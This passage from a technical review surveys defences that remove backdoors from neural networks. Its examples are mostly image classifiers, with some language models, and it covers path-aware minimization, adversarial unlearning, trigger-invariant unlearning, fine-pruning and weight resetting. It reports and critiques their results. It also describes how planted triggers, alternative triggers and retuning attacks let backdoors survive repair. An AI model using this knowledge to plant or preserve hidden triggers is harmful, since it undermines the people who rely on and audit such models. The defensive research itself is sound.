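Like FT-SAM, PAM computes its gradient at a displaced point, but the displacement is always towards W₀. Connectivity-based fine-tuning also works along the line towards W₀, but it raises the loss there, whereas PAM lowers it using images with corrected labels.

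### Scores before and after retuning

The table shows PAM's average results. The poisoning rate was 5%, except in the second row, where it was 10%. The last column gives the attack success rate for exact purification after the same retuning.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, backdoored | Clean accuracy, after PAM | Attack success after PAM | After retuning | Exact purification after retuning |
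|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.6% | 92.7% | 2.2% | 4.6% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 10% | 92.0% | 92.3% | 1.4% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 94.1% | 92.4% | 1.2% | 5.0% | 3.2% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 89.6% | 87.8% | 1.4% | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.8% | 75.6% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 73.1% | 68.2% | 1.6% | 7.5% | 0.9% |

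After retuning, PAM does far better than any of the other practical repairs. On the network in the table's first row, the others ended with attack success rates between 84% and 98%. PAM's worst results in absolute terms are for SSBA, whose success rate recovered to 14% on both ResNet-50 and Tiny-ImageNet.

PAM lowers clean accuracy by nearly two points on CIFAR-10, excluding the 10% row, where the backdoor had damaged one network and repair improved it. The loss rises to about three points on CIFAR-100 and five on Tiny-ImageNet. Exact purification lost only about two points on Tiny-ImageNet, so most of PAM's loss there is avoidable.

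Min and colleagues write that attack success after retuning averages below 4.5% across all three datasets. Their table gives 7.48% for Tiny-ImageNet, and three of the four CIFAR-10 averages are also slightly over 4.5%. The claim is true only as a single average over all six settings, about 4.4%. The Tiny-ImageNet figure is much lower than BTI-DBF's 61% after retuning, but a clean network reached only 1.4%, so PAM left part of the head start in place on the hardest of the three datasets.

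The comparison between PAM and BTI-DBF is the strongest evidence for Min and colleagues' diagnosis. Both methods train on estimated triggers with correct labels, so both could teach the network to ignore the trigger. With BTI-DBF alone, however, the first row's network regained 92% attack success, and combining the estimated triggers with sharpness-aware minimization did no better, at 97%. Only PAM's step towards W₀ brought the figure down to 4.6%. The direction in which the gradient is displaced evidently matters, not just the displacement itself. Along the lines between the PAM networks and the backdoored ones, the attack also fails over most of the length, much as it does for exact purification.

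### The step size

A larger ρ should leave a wider margin between the repaired network and the backdoor. It should also lower clean accuracy, because PAM measures the loss only at W̃, not at W, the network the defender will use. Results for the Blended attack on CIFAR-10 show both effects. The backdoored network's clean accuracy was 94.8%.

| ρ | Clean accuracy | Attack success after PAM | Attack success after retuning |
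|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.0% | 6.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.3 | 93.6% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.7 | 92.1% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 92.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Min and colleagues call the method relatively insensitive to ρ above 0.3. That is fair for attack success straight after the repair, which changes by only 0.4 points when ρ rises from 0.3 to 0.5. But the same increase cuts attack success after retuning by almost three quarters.

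The retuning test requires real triggered images, so it is useful to researchers who planted the backdoor themselves. Min and colleagues therefore suggest choosing ρ by clean accuracy, keeping it above a threshold such as 92%. For the Blended attack, the largest ρ in the table that meets this threshold is 0.7, which would have worked well. But the threshold has to suit the network. The backdoored DenseNet started with clean accuracy below 90%, so no value of ρ was likely to reach 92%.

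The main CIFAR-10 results depend on knowing the attack, which this rule doesn't require. Min and colleagues used ρ = 0.5 for Blended and SSBA but 0.9 for BadNets and the label-consistent attack. A defender doesn't know which attack was used, so can't choose ρ this way. PAM doesn't need a separate setting for each attack, since they used 0.4 for all of them on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. But the less impressive Tiny-ImageNet result may be a better guide to what a defender can expect.

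The triggers in the four attacks are also fairly easy to recover by trigger inversion, and PAM can only push the network away from the backdoor that BTI-DBF finds. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), a different group from the designers of FT-SAM, retested PAM on ten attacks, including some with harder triggers, in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. Attack success after retuning averaged 45%. Min and colleagues tested only image classifiers and left language models to later work.

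## Unlearning in a single stage and why it can fail

Path-aware minimization weakens the backdoor and protects clean accuracy in the same training run. Most purification methods also do both at once, and many are called unlearning, a term that originally meant removing the influence of particular training examples from a trained model. A defender who has the poisoned training set may be able to pick out real triggered examples to unlearn, while one who has only clean data must search for inputs that behave like them.

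### Gradient ascent on triggered examples

The simplest method runs the attacker's training backwards. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, write its objective as

minimise over θ: L_clean(θ) − L_trig(θ)

L_trig is the cross-entropy loss on triggered examples with the attacker's label. The minus sign makes training raise this loss, while the first term keeps the network accurate on clean data.

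If the network gives the attacker's label a probability of p, the loss on a triggered example is −log p, which has no upper limit. Its gradient with respect to the label's score (the number the network computes before turning scores into probabilities) is p − 1. At the start p is close to 1, so the gradient is close to zero. As the trigger stops working, p approaches zero and the gradient approaches −1, so the updates to the score are largest when the trigger no longer works. In ordinary training, by contrast, updates shrink as the network gets the answers right.

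*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports that gradient ascent on real triggered examples removed backdoors from CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. It removed even a backdoor from an attack designed to resist repair, but the method was unstable, and further training made the results worse. With reconstructed triggers, it often removed the backdoor but substantially reduced clean accuracy.

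### Training against worst-case perturbations

A defender without triggered examples can use adversarial unlearning, which searches for the small changes to clean images that most harm the network's predictions and trains the network to resist them. If the changes searched include the real trigger, a network that resists the most harmful change also resists the trigger.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, introduced I-BAU, which solves

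minimise over θ: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of H(δ, θ), where H(δ, θ) = (1/n) Σ L(f(x_i + δ; θ), y_i)

The same change δ is added to all n clean images, because a fixed trigger works on any image. The y_i are the correct labels.

The obvious procedure alternates between finding the worst δ and training the network against it. Zeng and colleagues ran this 20 times against a BadNets backdoor, and attack success fell slowly and erratically, with large differences between runs. One reason is that θ affects the loss in two ways, directly and through the choice of δ:

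total gradient = ∇_θH + (∇δ(θ))ᵀ∇_δH

Alternation leaves out the second term. This is harmless if the search finds a point where the loss is flat in δ, because ∇_δH is zero there, and so is the second term. In practice the search stops before reaching such a point, so I-BAU estimates the term. Its formula for ∇δ(θ) also assumes a flat point, so the correction is exact only where the second term is zero anyway. The correction still helped in practice, and attack success fell quickly and smoothly.

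With 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and 20% poisoning, I-BAU cut the success of seven attacks from nearly 100% to between 3% and 18%. Zeng and colleagues put chance at 10%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.5 points. I-BAU took about 7 seconds on average to bring attack success below 20%, compared with 45 seconds for the next fastest defence. It did worse in later tests by Zhu and colleagues, who retested path-aware minimization in 2026. After I-BAU, SIG still worked 94% of the time, and Narcissus, another attack that keeps every label plausible, worked almost every time.

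A single δ is also a poor match for triggers that differ from image to image. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces SAU, which lets the change vary by image. In its tests on CIFAR-10, the input-aware attack worked 63% of the time after I-BAU but only 1.3% of the time after SAU. The gap may depend on the settings, since Zhu and colleagues measured 4.3% for the same attack after I-BAU.

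SAU also narrows what the network has to unlearn. Many inputs that fool the network under repair have nothing to do with the backdoor, and training against them costs clean accuracy. A triggered image that still works must fool the backdoored network and the repaired one into giving the same wrong label. For each clean image x_i, SAU therefore looks for a nearby image x̃_i on which both networks are wrong and agree with each other. If ỹ_i is the backdoored network's label for x̃_i, training then solves

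minimise over θ: L_clean(θ) + average over i of −log(1 − p(ỹ_i | x̃_i, θ))

The second term counts only images for which ỹ_i is wrong, and it falls as the repaired network gives that label less probability.

The argument works only if the trigger lies within the search range. SAU changed each pixel by at most 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest change WaNet's warping makes to a pixel averages 0.17 on CIFAR-10 but 0.35 on Tiny ImageNet, where SAU failed to remove the WaNet backdoor.

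### Moving the trigger to another label

Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the attacker's label without specifying which label should replace it. Suppose a network assigns a triggered picture of a cat probabilities of 90% for automobile, 6% for truck and 2% for cat. Gradient ascent lowers the score for automobile and raises every other score in proportion to that label's probability, so the score for truck rises three times as fast as the score for cat. Attack success can fall to zero while the trigger makes the network classify cats as trucks. Chapagain and colleagues call this trigger shifting and credit the observation to earlier work on a stabilised form of gradient ascent.

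SAU's loss changes the scores in the same direction but scales the change by p/(1 − p), where p is now the probability of ỹ_i. This factor falls to zero with p, so the changes shrink as ỹ_i becomes unlikely. But the loss still raises the score of the most likely other label the most.

Wei and colleagues' results show that an attack can have a low success rate while the network still mislabels many triggered images. After SAU, the Blended attack on Tiny ImageNet succeeded 0.06% of the time, but the network labelled 25% of triggered images correctly, compared with 50% of clean ones. On CIFAR-10, the SIG attack succeeded 1.7% of the time, and the network labelled 58% of triggered images correctly. Some of these errors probably occur because the trigger obscures the picture. Accuracy on SIG images was also 58% after FT-SAM, whose loss doesn't push the network away from any label, and after SAU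 the network labelled images with the small BadNets patch almost as accurately as clean ones. Wei and colleagues did not report how a network without a backdoor labels the same triggered images, so the share of errors due to shifting is unknown.

Chapagain and colleagues looked for shifting in five language models trained to classify text. Their triggers were a rare word, a fixed phrase and an unusual sentence structure. They measured accuracy on triggered texts with the correct labels and compared it with that of a model retrained on clean data. Their remedy, trigger-invariant contrastive unlearning (TICU), compares each clean text x with a copy x_t that contains the trigger:

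minimise over θ: L_clean + λ₁[KL(f(x) ‖ f(x_t)) + KL(f(x_t) ‖ f(x))] + λ₂[1 − cos(h(x), h(x_t))] + λ₃‖θ − θ_b‖²

Here f gives the predicted probabilities, h gives the hidden features, and θ_b denotes the backdoored weights. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The λ₁ term trains the network to make the same prediction with and without the trigger, so the loss specifies what it should predict for triggered texts. The λ₂ term trains it to produce the same features in both cases, and the last term limits how far the weights move.

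TICU came closer to the retrained model than the strongest alternative did in 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and trigger. The most striking gain was on LLaMA-2, where TICU's triggered accuracy was 0.4 points from the retrained model's and the alternative's was 12 points away, although the alternative's result had a standard deviation of 14 points over three runs. In 28 of the 45 combinations, however, more texts still flipped to the attacker's label after TICU than after the alternative. When the trigger was a sentence structure, both methods left Mistral's accuracy on a news dataset about 32 points below the retrained model's.

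These results don't show how common trigger shifting is, because Chapagain and colleagues give no figures for plain gradient ascent. Two of their three datasets also have only two classes, so a triggered text that loses the attacker's label must get the other one, which is correct unless the attacker's label was already right. On the news dataset, which has four classes, TICU came closer to the retrained model in 10 of 15 combinations, the same share as overall.

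TICU needs to know or estimate the trigger. In these tests, a clustering method found candidate poisoned examples in the training data. A defender with that information could also train on triggered inputs with their correct labels, as exact purification does. This teaches the model which class to assign those inputs, so the defender doesn't need a second stage to avoid shifting.

### Other triggers for the same backdoor

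Correct labels on the known trigger may not protect the network against other inputs. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that a backdoor creates a region of feature space that many different patterns can reach. They estimate the direction towards it as

d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖

where μ_trig and μ_clean are the average features of triggered and clean images. For a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10, they moved the features of clean images along d. The probability of the attacker's label rose from about 7% to 90% at 60% of the distance that the trigger moves them, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

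They then searched for alternative triggers by changing each image slightly to raise both the attacker's label and the movement along d:

maximise over x: −CE(f(x), y_t) + β⟨φ(x), d⟩

CE is the cross-entropy loss, y_t the attacker's label and φ(x) the image's features. After repair with BAN, which fine-tunes a network against noise in its neurons, the original triggers worked 9% to 21% of the time on CIFAR-10, but the alternative triggers worked 74% to 87% of the time. After NAD, the original triggers worked 8% to 10% of the time and the alternative ones 63% to 85%. Fine-tuning on the original trigger with correct labels also left many alternative triggers working.

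Abad and colleagues did not run their search on clean networks, so the experiments lack a crucial control. Anyone with access to a network's weights can usually find small changes that push an image into a chosen class, even if the network has no backdoor. Before any repair, an ordinary search that ignored d also succeeded at least 97% of the time on CIFAR-10 for three of the four backdoors. Movement along d is weak evidence of a backdoor, because moving along d mostly raises the score of the attacker's label, as any successful change must do.

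After training on the alternative triggers with correct labels, a new search still succeeded more than 95% of the time for three of the four attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet. This result doesn't show that the backdoor survived either, because ordinary adversarial examples are similarly hard to remove.

Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that training on the real trigger removes more than the network's response to that trigger. They attacked networks trained this way using only queries, altering each image separately, and succeeded 1.5% of the time on average. Their attacker had less access than Abad and colleagues', so the two results are compatible. Alternative triggers are a reason to test repaired networks on more than the original pattern, but there is little proof so far that these triggers use what remains of a backdoor.

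### Losing clean accuracy

Training against a wide range of perturbations can also make the network ignore features it needs to classify clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, SAU lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 to 5.7 points on five of the six attacks, and in one later test clean accuracy after SAU fell to 65%. Over eight attacks on CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues found that SAU lowered clean accuracy by an average of 6.1 points and I-BAU by 3.1.

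I-BAU loses more clean accuracy under harder conditions. When Zeng and colleagues planted seven triggers with seven different targets in one CIFAR-10 network, I-BAU lost 8.5 points of clean accuracy while reducing average attack success to 13%. With a single trigger but only 100 clean images, it lost 8 points while reducing attack success to 4%.

### Paths from the original to the unlearned model

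Low-loss paths are another way to check what unlearning has changed. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, studied models, mostly language models, that had to forget part of their training data. They did not test backdoors, but their comparison with retraining is still relevant because a model retrained without the unwanted data never learned it.

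They first followed the straight line from the original model to the unlearned one. Models along much of this line behaved like the original. Further along, word-for-word recall of the unwanted text fell before knowledge of its content did, a pattern they call "first suppress, then unlearn". A test of recall alone would have suggested that unlearning had succeeded while the model still knew the content.

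Cheng and Amiri also traced straight lines in weight space between unlearned and retrained models. For most methods, measures of forgetting did not change smoothly along these lines, even when the two models performed equally well on other data. The exception was negative preference optimization, which treats the unwanted outputs as answers to avoid and is more stable than gradient ascent. Cheng and Amiri conclude that most approximate unlearning works by a different mechanism from retraining.

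This interpretation relies on Lubana and colleagues' conjecture that a barrier indicates that the models use different mechanisms. Kwok and colleagues found that barriers can also appear between two copies of a language model fine-tuned on the same task. But here, performance on the data to be kept stayed fairly level along most of the lines, so a general mismatch between the models is a less likely explanation.

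Models along a smooth path can still behave differently. On one curve between two unlearned models, recall and knowledge of the unwanted text hardly changed, but a measure of privacy leakage varied between −100 and +100. Averaging several models along a curve produced one that better resisted relearning, in which an attacker fine-tunes the model on unrelated text to bring back the forgotten knowledge. This is some evidence that a further step can make unlearning last, although the test involved hazardous cybersecurity knowledge rather than a backdoor trigger.

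### When is unlearning complete?

Zhu and colleagues argue that a single stage can be enough if it unlearns the right thing. They define complete unlearning by comparison with f_c, a network trained only on the clean task. The repaired network f_u must satisfy

f_u(x) = f_c(x) for every clean and every triggered input x

This is much stricter than a low attack success rate, since it rules out shifted triggers and lost accuracy.

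To find out what training would achieve it, Zhu and colleagues treat the network's history as three tasks in sequence: the clean task, the backdoor and the unlearning. The weights after each are θ_c, θ_b and θ_u. Like Zhang and colleagues, they assume that the outputs change linearly with the weights, which is approximately true for very wide networks. Unlearning then changes the output by ∇f(x) · (θ_u − θ_b). On clean inputs, the backdoored network already agrees with f_c, so this change must be zero. On triggered inputs, it must cancel what the backdoor added:

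∇f(x) · (θ_u − θ_b) = −∇f(x) · (θ_b − θ_c)

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the unlearning task must align with the backdoor task but have the opposite effect, and must be orthogonal to the clean task. The equations alone don't require a direct reversal, because weights can also move in directions that affect neither clean nor triggered inputs. But the condition is a useful target for training.

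Accuracy and removal conflict when the clean and backdoor gradients are not orthogonal, because no step can then be parallel to the backdoor gradient and orthogonal to the clean one. Zhang and colleagues measured these gradients and found that they were not exactly orthogonal. Treating the two tasks as sequential also assumes that they barely interfere, but a real network learns them together.

A clean network would label the ideal training image correctly, while the backdoored network would give it the attacker's label. Real triggered images usually have this property, but an ordinary adversarial image may not, because it can exploit a weakness that a clean network shares.

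### BI-BAU step by step

Zhu and colleagues' method, blind inversion-backdoor adversarial unlearning (BI-BAU), tries to find such images without knowing the trigger or having a clean network. The version for an unknown target label works as follows:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the backdoored network and start the repair from the same weights.
2. For each clean image x, search for a nearby image x̃ that the frozen copy mislabels but the network under repair still labels correctly. The network under repair stands in for the missing clean one.
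3. Make the search favour images whose features move along w_b − w, the difference between the last-layer weights of the frozen network and those of the network under repair. A further term controls the angle between this movement and the original features, to limit interference with the clean task.
4. Train the network on x and x̃, both with the correct label.
5. During this training, penalise changes to weights that matter for clean images and encourage changes to weights that matter for the images x̃.
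6. Return to step 2 with the updated network.

At the start, w equals w_b, so the direction in step 3 is zero and gives no guidance until the last layer has moved. The encouragement in step 5 comes from adding this term to the loss:

1 / (1 + (θ_b − θ)ᵀF_u(θ_b − θ))

F_u is the Fisher matrix for the images x̃. The term shrinks as the weights move away from their backdoored values in directions that affect the network's predictions on those images. BI-BAU therefore searches for trigger-like images and also pushes the network away from its backdoored state.

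The table gives averages for ten attacks on an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The ideal reference uses real triggered images, like exact purification.

| Repair | Clean accuracy | Attack success | After retuning | After query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 97.0% | | |
| Ideal reference | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% | 1.5% |
| BI-BAU | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% | 5.8% |
| Path-aware minimization | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% | 30.7% |
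| BTI-DBF | 85.9% | 25.5% | 68.3% | 56.2% |
| SAU | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% | 45.7% |

After retuning, attack success averaged 12.48% for BI-BAU and 10.04% for the ideal reference. These averages are misleadingly close because two attacks account for almost all of the reference's average. Refool, which adds a reflection to the image, recovered to 71%, and ISSBA recovered to 26%. On the other eight attacks, the reference averaged 0.4% and BI-BAU 13%. BI-BAU did worst on SIG, which recovered to 34%.

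The advantage over path-aware minimization is large, but its size is uncertain. In this test, BadNets recovered to 58% after path-aware minimization, while Min and colleagues reported an average of 4.6% over four attacks that included BadNets. Harder triggers can't explain that difference, so the settings must also matter.

### One stage or a poor estimate of the trigger?

The ideal reference, which trains on real triggered images and clean images together with no later repair, is the best evidence that one stage can be enough. It resisted retuning on eight of the ten attacks. Refool is harder to explain, because attack success recovered to 71% even though the defender had the true trigger. Refool may simply be easy to learn from a few examples. Checking this would require retuning a network that never had a backdoor, which the comparison does not include.

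A poor estimate of the trigger therefore explains much of the problem, but it can't explain all of it, because path-aware minimization resisted retuning far better than BTI-DBF did with the same estimated triggers. Training also has to keep changing the network's weights after the estimated trigger stops working.

Zhu and colleagues' experiments with the components of BI-BAU support the same conclusion. They started from plain adversarial training and added two groups of terms. The accuracy terms protect clean predictions and the weights they depend on. The backdoor terms control the features in step 3 and promote weight changes in step 5. The table shows results averaged over four attacks.

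| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 85.1% | 65.7% |
| With accuracy terms | 87.1% | 74.6% |
| With backdoor terms | 80.8% | 6.8% |
| With both | 84.2% | 5.5% |

All four versions have one stage, so the number of stages can't explain the fall from 66% to 7%. But the backdoor terms both improve the search and push the weights further, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

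Defenders can also improve the estimate without reconstructing the trigger's appearance. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, estimate the trigger's effect on the features that enter the last layer. For each class k, they find the smallest vector s that moves every clean image into that class:

minimise over s: ½‖s‖², subject to (w_k − w_j)ᵀ(s + h(x_i)) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j

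Here w_k and w_j are the last-layer weights for the two classes, and h(x_i) is the image's feature vector. An unusually short s suggests that k is the attacker's target, because the backdoor has made that class easier to reach. Fine-tuning then trains the network to keep the correct label when s is added to the features. In the CIFAR-10 example, s closely matched the real trigger's effect. The method doesn't have to model a patch, a warp or a reflection, and it might also work against alternative triggers that move the features in the same direction.

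Better estimates won't remove the conflict between unlearning and clean accuracy when the backdoor and clean tasks overlap. Zhu and colleagues tested this with attacks that made the features of triggered images nearly match those of real images of the target class. BI-BAU kept average attack success after retuning at 7.7%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 74.8%. A second stage has the most to offer in such cases, provided it can restore those 17.6 points without also restoring the backdoor.

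## Unlearning or pruning first, then repairing the model

A defender who plans to restore clean accuracy later can damage the network more heavily while breaking the backdoor. But the repair may also restore the backdoor, because training on clean data does not penalise it. Two-stage symmetry connectivity repairs the network along a trained curve. Simpler designs retrain the damaged network directly, average it with another network, or try to prune precisely enough to need no repair.

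### Fine-pruning

The pattern goes back to *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018). The defender runs clean inputs through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. The defender then deletes neurons, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy has dropped by a set amount, and fine-tunes the remaining network. Neurons that respond only to the trigger are inactive on clean data, so pruning removes them early, whereas fine-tuning alone would leave them unchanged.

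The table shows attack success on three tasks, with pruning stopped at a drop of about 4% in clean accuracy.

| Task and trigger | No repair | Fine-tuning alone | Pruning alone | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, sunglasses | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits, noise | 77% | 44% | 13% | 2% |
| Traffic signs, sticky note | 99% | 92% | 35% | 29% |

Pruning caused most of the drop in the backdoor's success rate. Fine-tuning brought clean accuracy back to within 0.2 points of its original level and further weakened the speech backdoor. The traffic-sign attack has no target label, so any error the trigger causes counts as a successful attack.

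Liu and colleagues also designed an attack against pruning. The attacker prunes a clean network, trains the backdoor into the remaining neurons, and then puts the deleted neurons back as decoys, which a defender who prunes will remove first. On the speech task, pruning alone then had to cut clean accuracy by 55% to weaken the attack as much as before, but fine-pruning reduced attack success to zero. They argue that fine-tuning can change the backdoor neurons because the ordinary task now uses them too. This explanation must be incomplete, because fine-tuning without pruning left the speech attack working 52% of the time.

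Fine-pruning often fails against later attacks because low activity on clean images doesn't reliably show where a backdoor is. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Wei and colleagues, the average attack success rate was still 52% after fine-pruning.

### Selective amnesia

Selective amnesia makes no attempt to locate the backdoor. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Amnesia*, are a different group from the designers of FT-SAM and BI-BAU. Their method disrupts everything the network has learned and then retrains only the ordinary task:

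1. Give every image in a small clean set a random wrong label, and train the network on the result. Draw new wrong labels for each pass.
2. Stop when accuracy on these images falls below a threshold, which is 20% for ten classes.
3. Train on a second clean set with correct labels until accuracy on it reaches 97% of the original level.

The first stage is very short. In one test, a VGG-16 network started with 92% clean accuracy and 99% attack success. After a single training pass over 1,000 relabelled CIFAR-10 images, which took four weight updates, both scores had fallen almost to zero.

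A network that guessed at random would be right 10% of the time, so this one, with accuracy near zero, must still separate the classes fairly well to be wrong so consistently. Zhu and colleagues found that the layers near the input hardly changed while those near the output changed most, which helps explain why clean accuracy recovers quickly. At this point, the low attack success rate is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone, because clean accuracy has collapsed too.

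The scores after the second stage are therefore more informative. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, which used 50 images for forgetting and 5,000 for recovery, a VGG-16 network with a reflection backdoor ended at 91.0% clean accuracy and 1.2% attack success. Another VGG-16 network with a TrojanNet backdoor, which attaches a small trigger-detecting network to the original, ended at 94.3% clean accuracy and 3.7% attack success. Across all eight combinations of attack and architecture, the method reduced clean accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points.

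Zhu and colleagues use a linear approximation to explain why the second stage does not revive the backdoor. It is the same approximation as in the work on orthogonality described earlier, but taken around the weights after forgetting. Training on the recovery images moves the weights along combinations of those images' gradients, so it changes the output for another image only to the extent that its gradient overlaps with theirs. Clean test images resemble the recovery images, so the network relearns them. Zhu and colleagues argue that the gradients of triggered images overlap much less, so the network still responds to those images as it did after forgetting, when the trigger no longer worked.

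This argument has two weaknesses. First, the first stage also trains only on clean images, so a small overlap would stop the network from forgetting the backdoor then, just as it stops the network from relearning it during recovery. Second, if recovery hardly affected triggered images, the network would keep mislabelling them. Zhu and colleagues don't measure accuracy on triggered images, so this prediction is untested.

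A simpler explanation is that the overlap is large, since a picture of a cat with a patch in the corner is still mostly a picture of a cat. Both stages would then affect triggered images, and the second would pull them towards their correct labels because training on clean images doesn't reward giving them the attacker's label. Recovery still isn't guaranteed to be safe, because the original backdoored weights also fit the clean data well and training could drift back towards them.

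Some backdoors survived. With 500 recovery images, an attack that makes triggered and clean features hard to tell apart still worked about 22% of the time. The method was also less effective against "natural" backdoors, patterns that fool a network although nobody planted them. Their success rate fell from between 72% and 85% to between 43% and 60%. Recovering with 1,000 test images instead of 500 training images lowered it further, to between 29% and 34%. As with fine-tuning, images that the network has not fitted may make better repair data, although this set was also twice as large.

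Zhu and colleagues say they suppress the backdoor without removing every trace of it. When they fine-tuned repaired networks on 10,000 images, attack success returned to at least 89% once more than 4% of the images (over 400) carried the trigger. Min and colleagues' retuning attack used at most ten triggered images. A network that never had a backdoor would probably learn one from 400, so the test can't show how much of the old backdoor was left.

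Contamination of the recovery set did harm much sooner. Zhu and colleagues measured the harm by fidelity, which is clean accuracy minus attack success rate, divided by the original clean accuracy. One triggered image among 5,000 lowered average fidelity from 98% to 95%, and 50 lowered it to 65%. If clean accuracy held up, the attack succeeded about a third of the time with 50 triggered images.

### Resetting the weights that change most

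Lin, Liu and colleagues, in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024), also make the network forget the clean task, but they use the resulting network only to identify which neurons to repair. They compared unlearning by gradient ascent on clean images with the same process on triggered images. The neurons whose weights changed most in one case also tended to change most in the other, so a defender with only clean images can estimate which neurons matter to the backdoor.

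For neuron k, the weight change is

NWC_k = Σ |θ_ul,ki − θ_bd,ki|, summed over the neuron's weights i

where θ_bd are the backdoored weights and θ_ul the weights after unlearning. The first stage runs as follows:

1. Train a copy of the network to raise its loss on clean images until its accuracy falls to 10%.
2. Compute each neuron's weight change and select the top 15% of neurons.
3. Go back to the original network. Among all the weights of the selected neurons, set the 70% that changed most to zero.

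Lin and colleagues suggest that neurons that respond strongly to the trigger are the easiest to modify. Unlearning clean images strengthens those responses further, which masks the ordinary signal and severely reduces clean accuracy.

The second stage is fine-tuning with a penalty on the size of the gradient:

minimise over θ: L_clean(θ) + λ‖∇L_clean(θ)‖

Lin and colleagues observed that neurons in backdoored networks have larger gradients than those in clean ones. They call such neurons more "active", and the penalty is meant to limit this activity. They implement it by adding 30% of the gradient at the current weights to 70% of the gradient a short step uphill. Using only the second gradient would be ordinary sharpness-aware minimization, so the repair stage is close to FT-SAM applied to a network that has already lost its backdoor.

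The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 clean images and 10% poisoning. LF is an attack with a low-frequency trigger. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by attack success.

| Attack | No repair | After resetting weights | Then plain fine-tuning | Or fine-tuning with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.3% / 95.0% | 80.9% / 0% | 90.7% / 1.7% | 90.7% / 1.4% |
| Blended | 93.5% / 99.9% | 82.7% / 0% | 91.4% / 6.4% | 91.6% / 2.6% |
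| LF | 93.2% / 99.3% | 82.4% / 0% | 91.5% / 5.6% | 91.2% / 2.6% |
| SSBA | 92.9% / 97.9% | 83.1% / 0% | 91.1% / 7.6% | 91.6% / 1.7% |

The reset lowers clean accuracy by about 10 points, and fine-tuning recovers most of that loss. Plain fine-tuning also brings back a little of the backdoor, even though it uses only clean images. The penalty roughly halves this effect for Blended and LF and nearly eliminates it for SSBA.

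The attack success rates of zero after the first stage may make that stage look more effective than it would be in practice. They match figures from another experiment, in which Lin and colleagues reset more and more neurons until attack success first fell to 0.05% or less. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can't choose the stopping point this way. The final scores match those from the main experiments, which used the fixed settings.

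Over eight attacks, those settings reduced average attack success from 97.3% to 2.2% and slightly raised average clean accuracy. The gain again came from networks that the backdoors had damaged, here three of the eight, while the other five lost between 0.6 and 2 points. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy fell from 56.2% to 53.8% and attack success from 99.2% to 1.0%. The method was less effective at 1% poisoning, perhaps because the backdoor neurons' weights then change less distinctively.

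Fine-tuning removed backdoors less effectively at lower learning rates. Average attack success was 2.2% at a learning rate of 0.01, 7.1% at 0.001, and 15.4% at 0.0001, where the Blended attack worked 29% of the time. One possible reason is that small steps take the network only to the nearest good solution, close to its original weights, while larger steps move it further away. Clean accuracy is a poor guide to choosing the learning rate too, since it was highest at 0.001. Lin and colleagues did not run a retuning test, so nobody knows how easily these repaired networks would relearn the trigger.

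### Repair without any data

A year later, the same group removed the need for clean images. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models*, found that unlearning random noise with random labels also changes the weights of backdoor neurons most. The first stage of their method takes 20 steps of gradient ascent on noise, ranks the neurons by how much their weights changed, and prunes the highest-ranked ones from the original network.

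The defender can't fine-tune without data, so the accuracy has to come from somewhere else. The backdoored network still has it, and the second stage combines the two networks:

θ* = λθ̃ + (1 − λ)θ_bd

Here θ̃ is the pruned network after its neurons have gone through optimal transport, a method for moving mass from one distribution to another at the lowest total cost. For each layer, it solves

minimise over T: Σ T_ij C_ij, subject to Σ_j T_ij = 1/n and Σ_i T_ij = b_j

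T_ij is the mass that neuron i of the pruned network sends to position j in the backdoored one, and C_ij is the distance between their weights. All n neurons in the pruned layer have equal mass. The share of mass b_j that position j must receive is proportional to how much its weights changed during unlearning, so suspected backdoor positions receive the most. The new neuron at position j is the average of the pruned layer's neurons, weighted by the mass each sends there.

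Suppose a layer has four neurons, and pruning has set the fourth to zero. Each has a mass of 0.25, and the four positions must receive 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5. The cheapest plan fills each of the first three positions from its own neuron and sends all the surplus to the fourth. The new fourth neuron is then 0.3w₁ + 0.1w₂ + 0.1w₃. With λ = 0.5, the final version is

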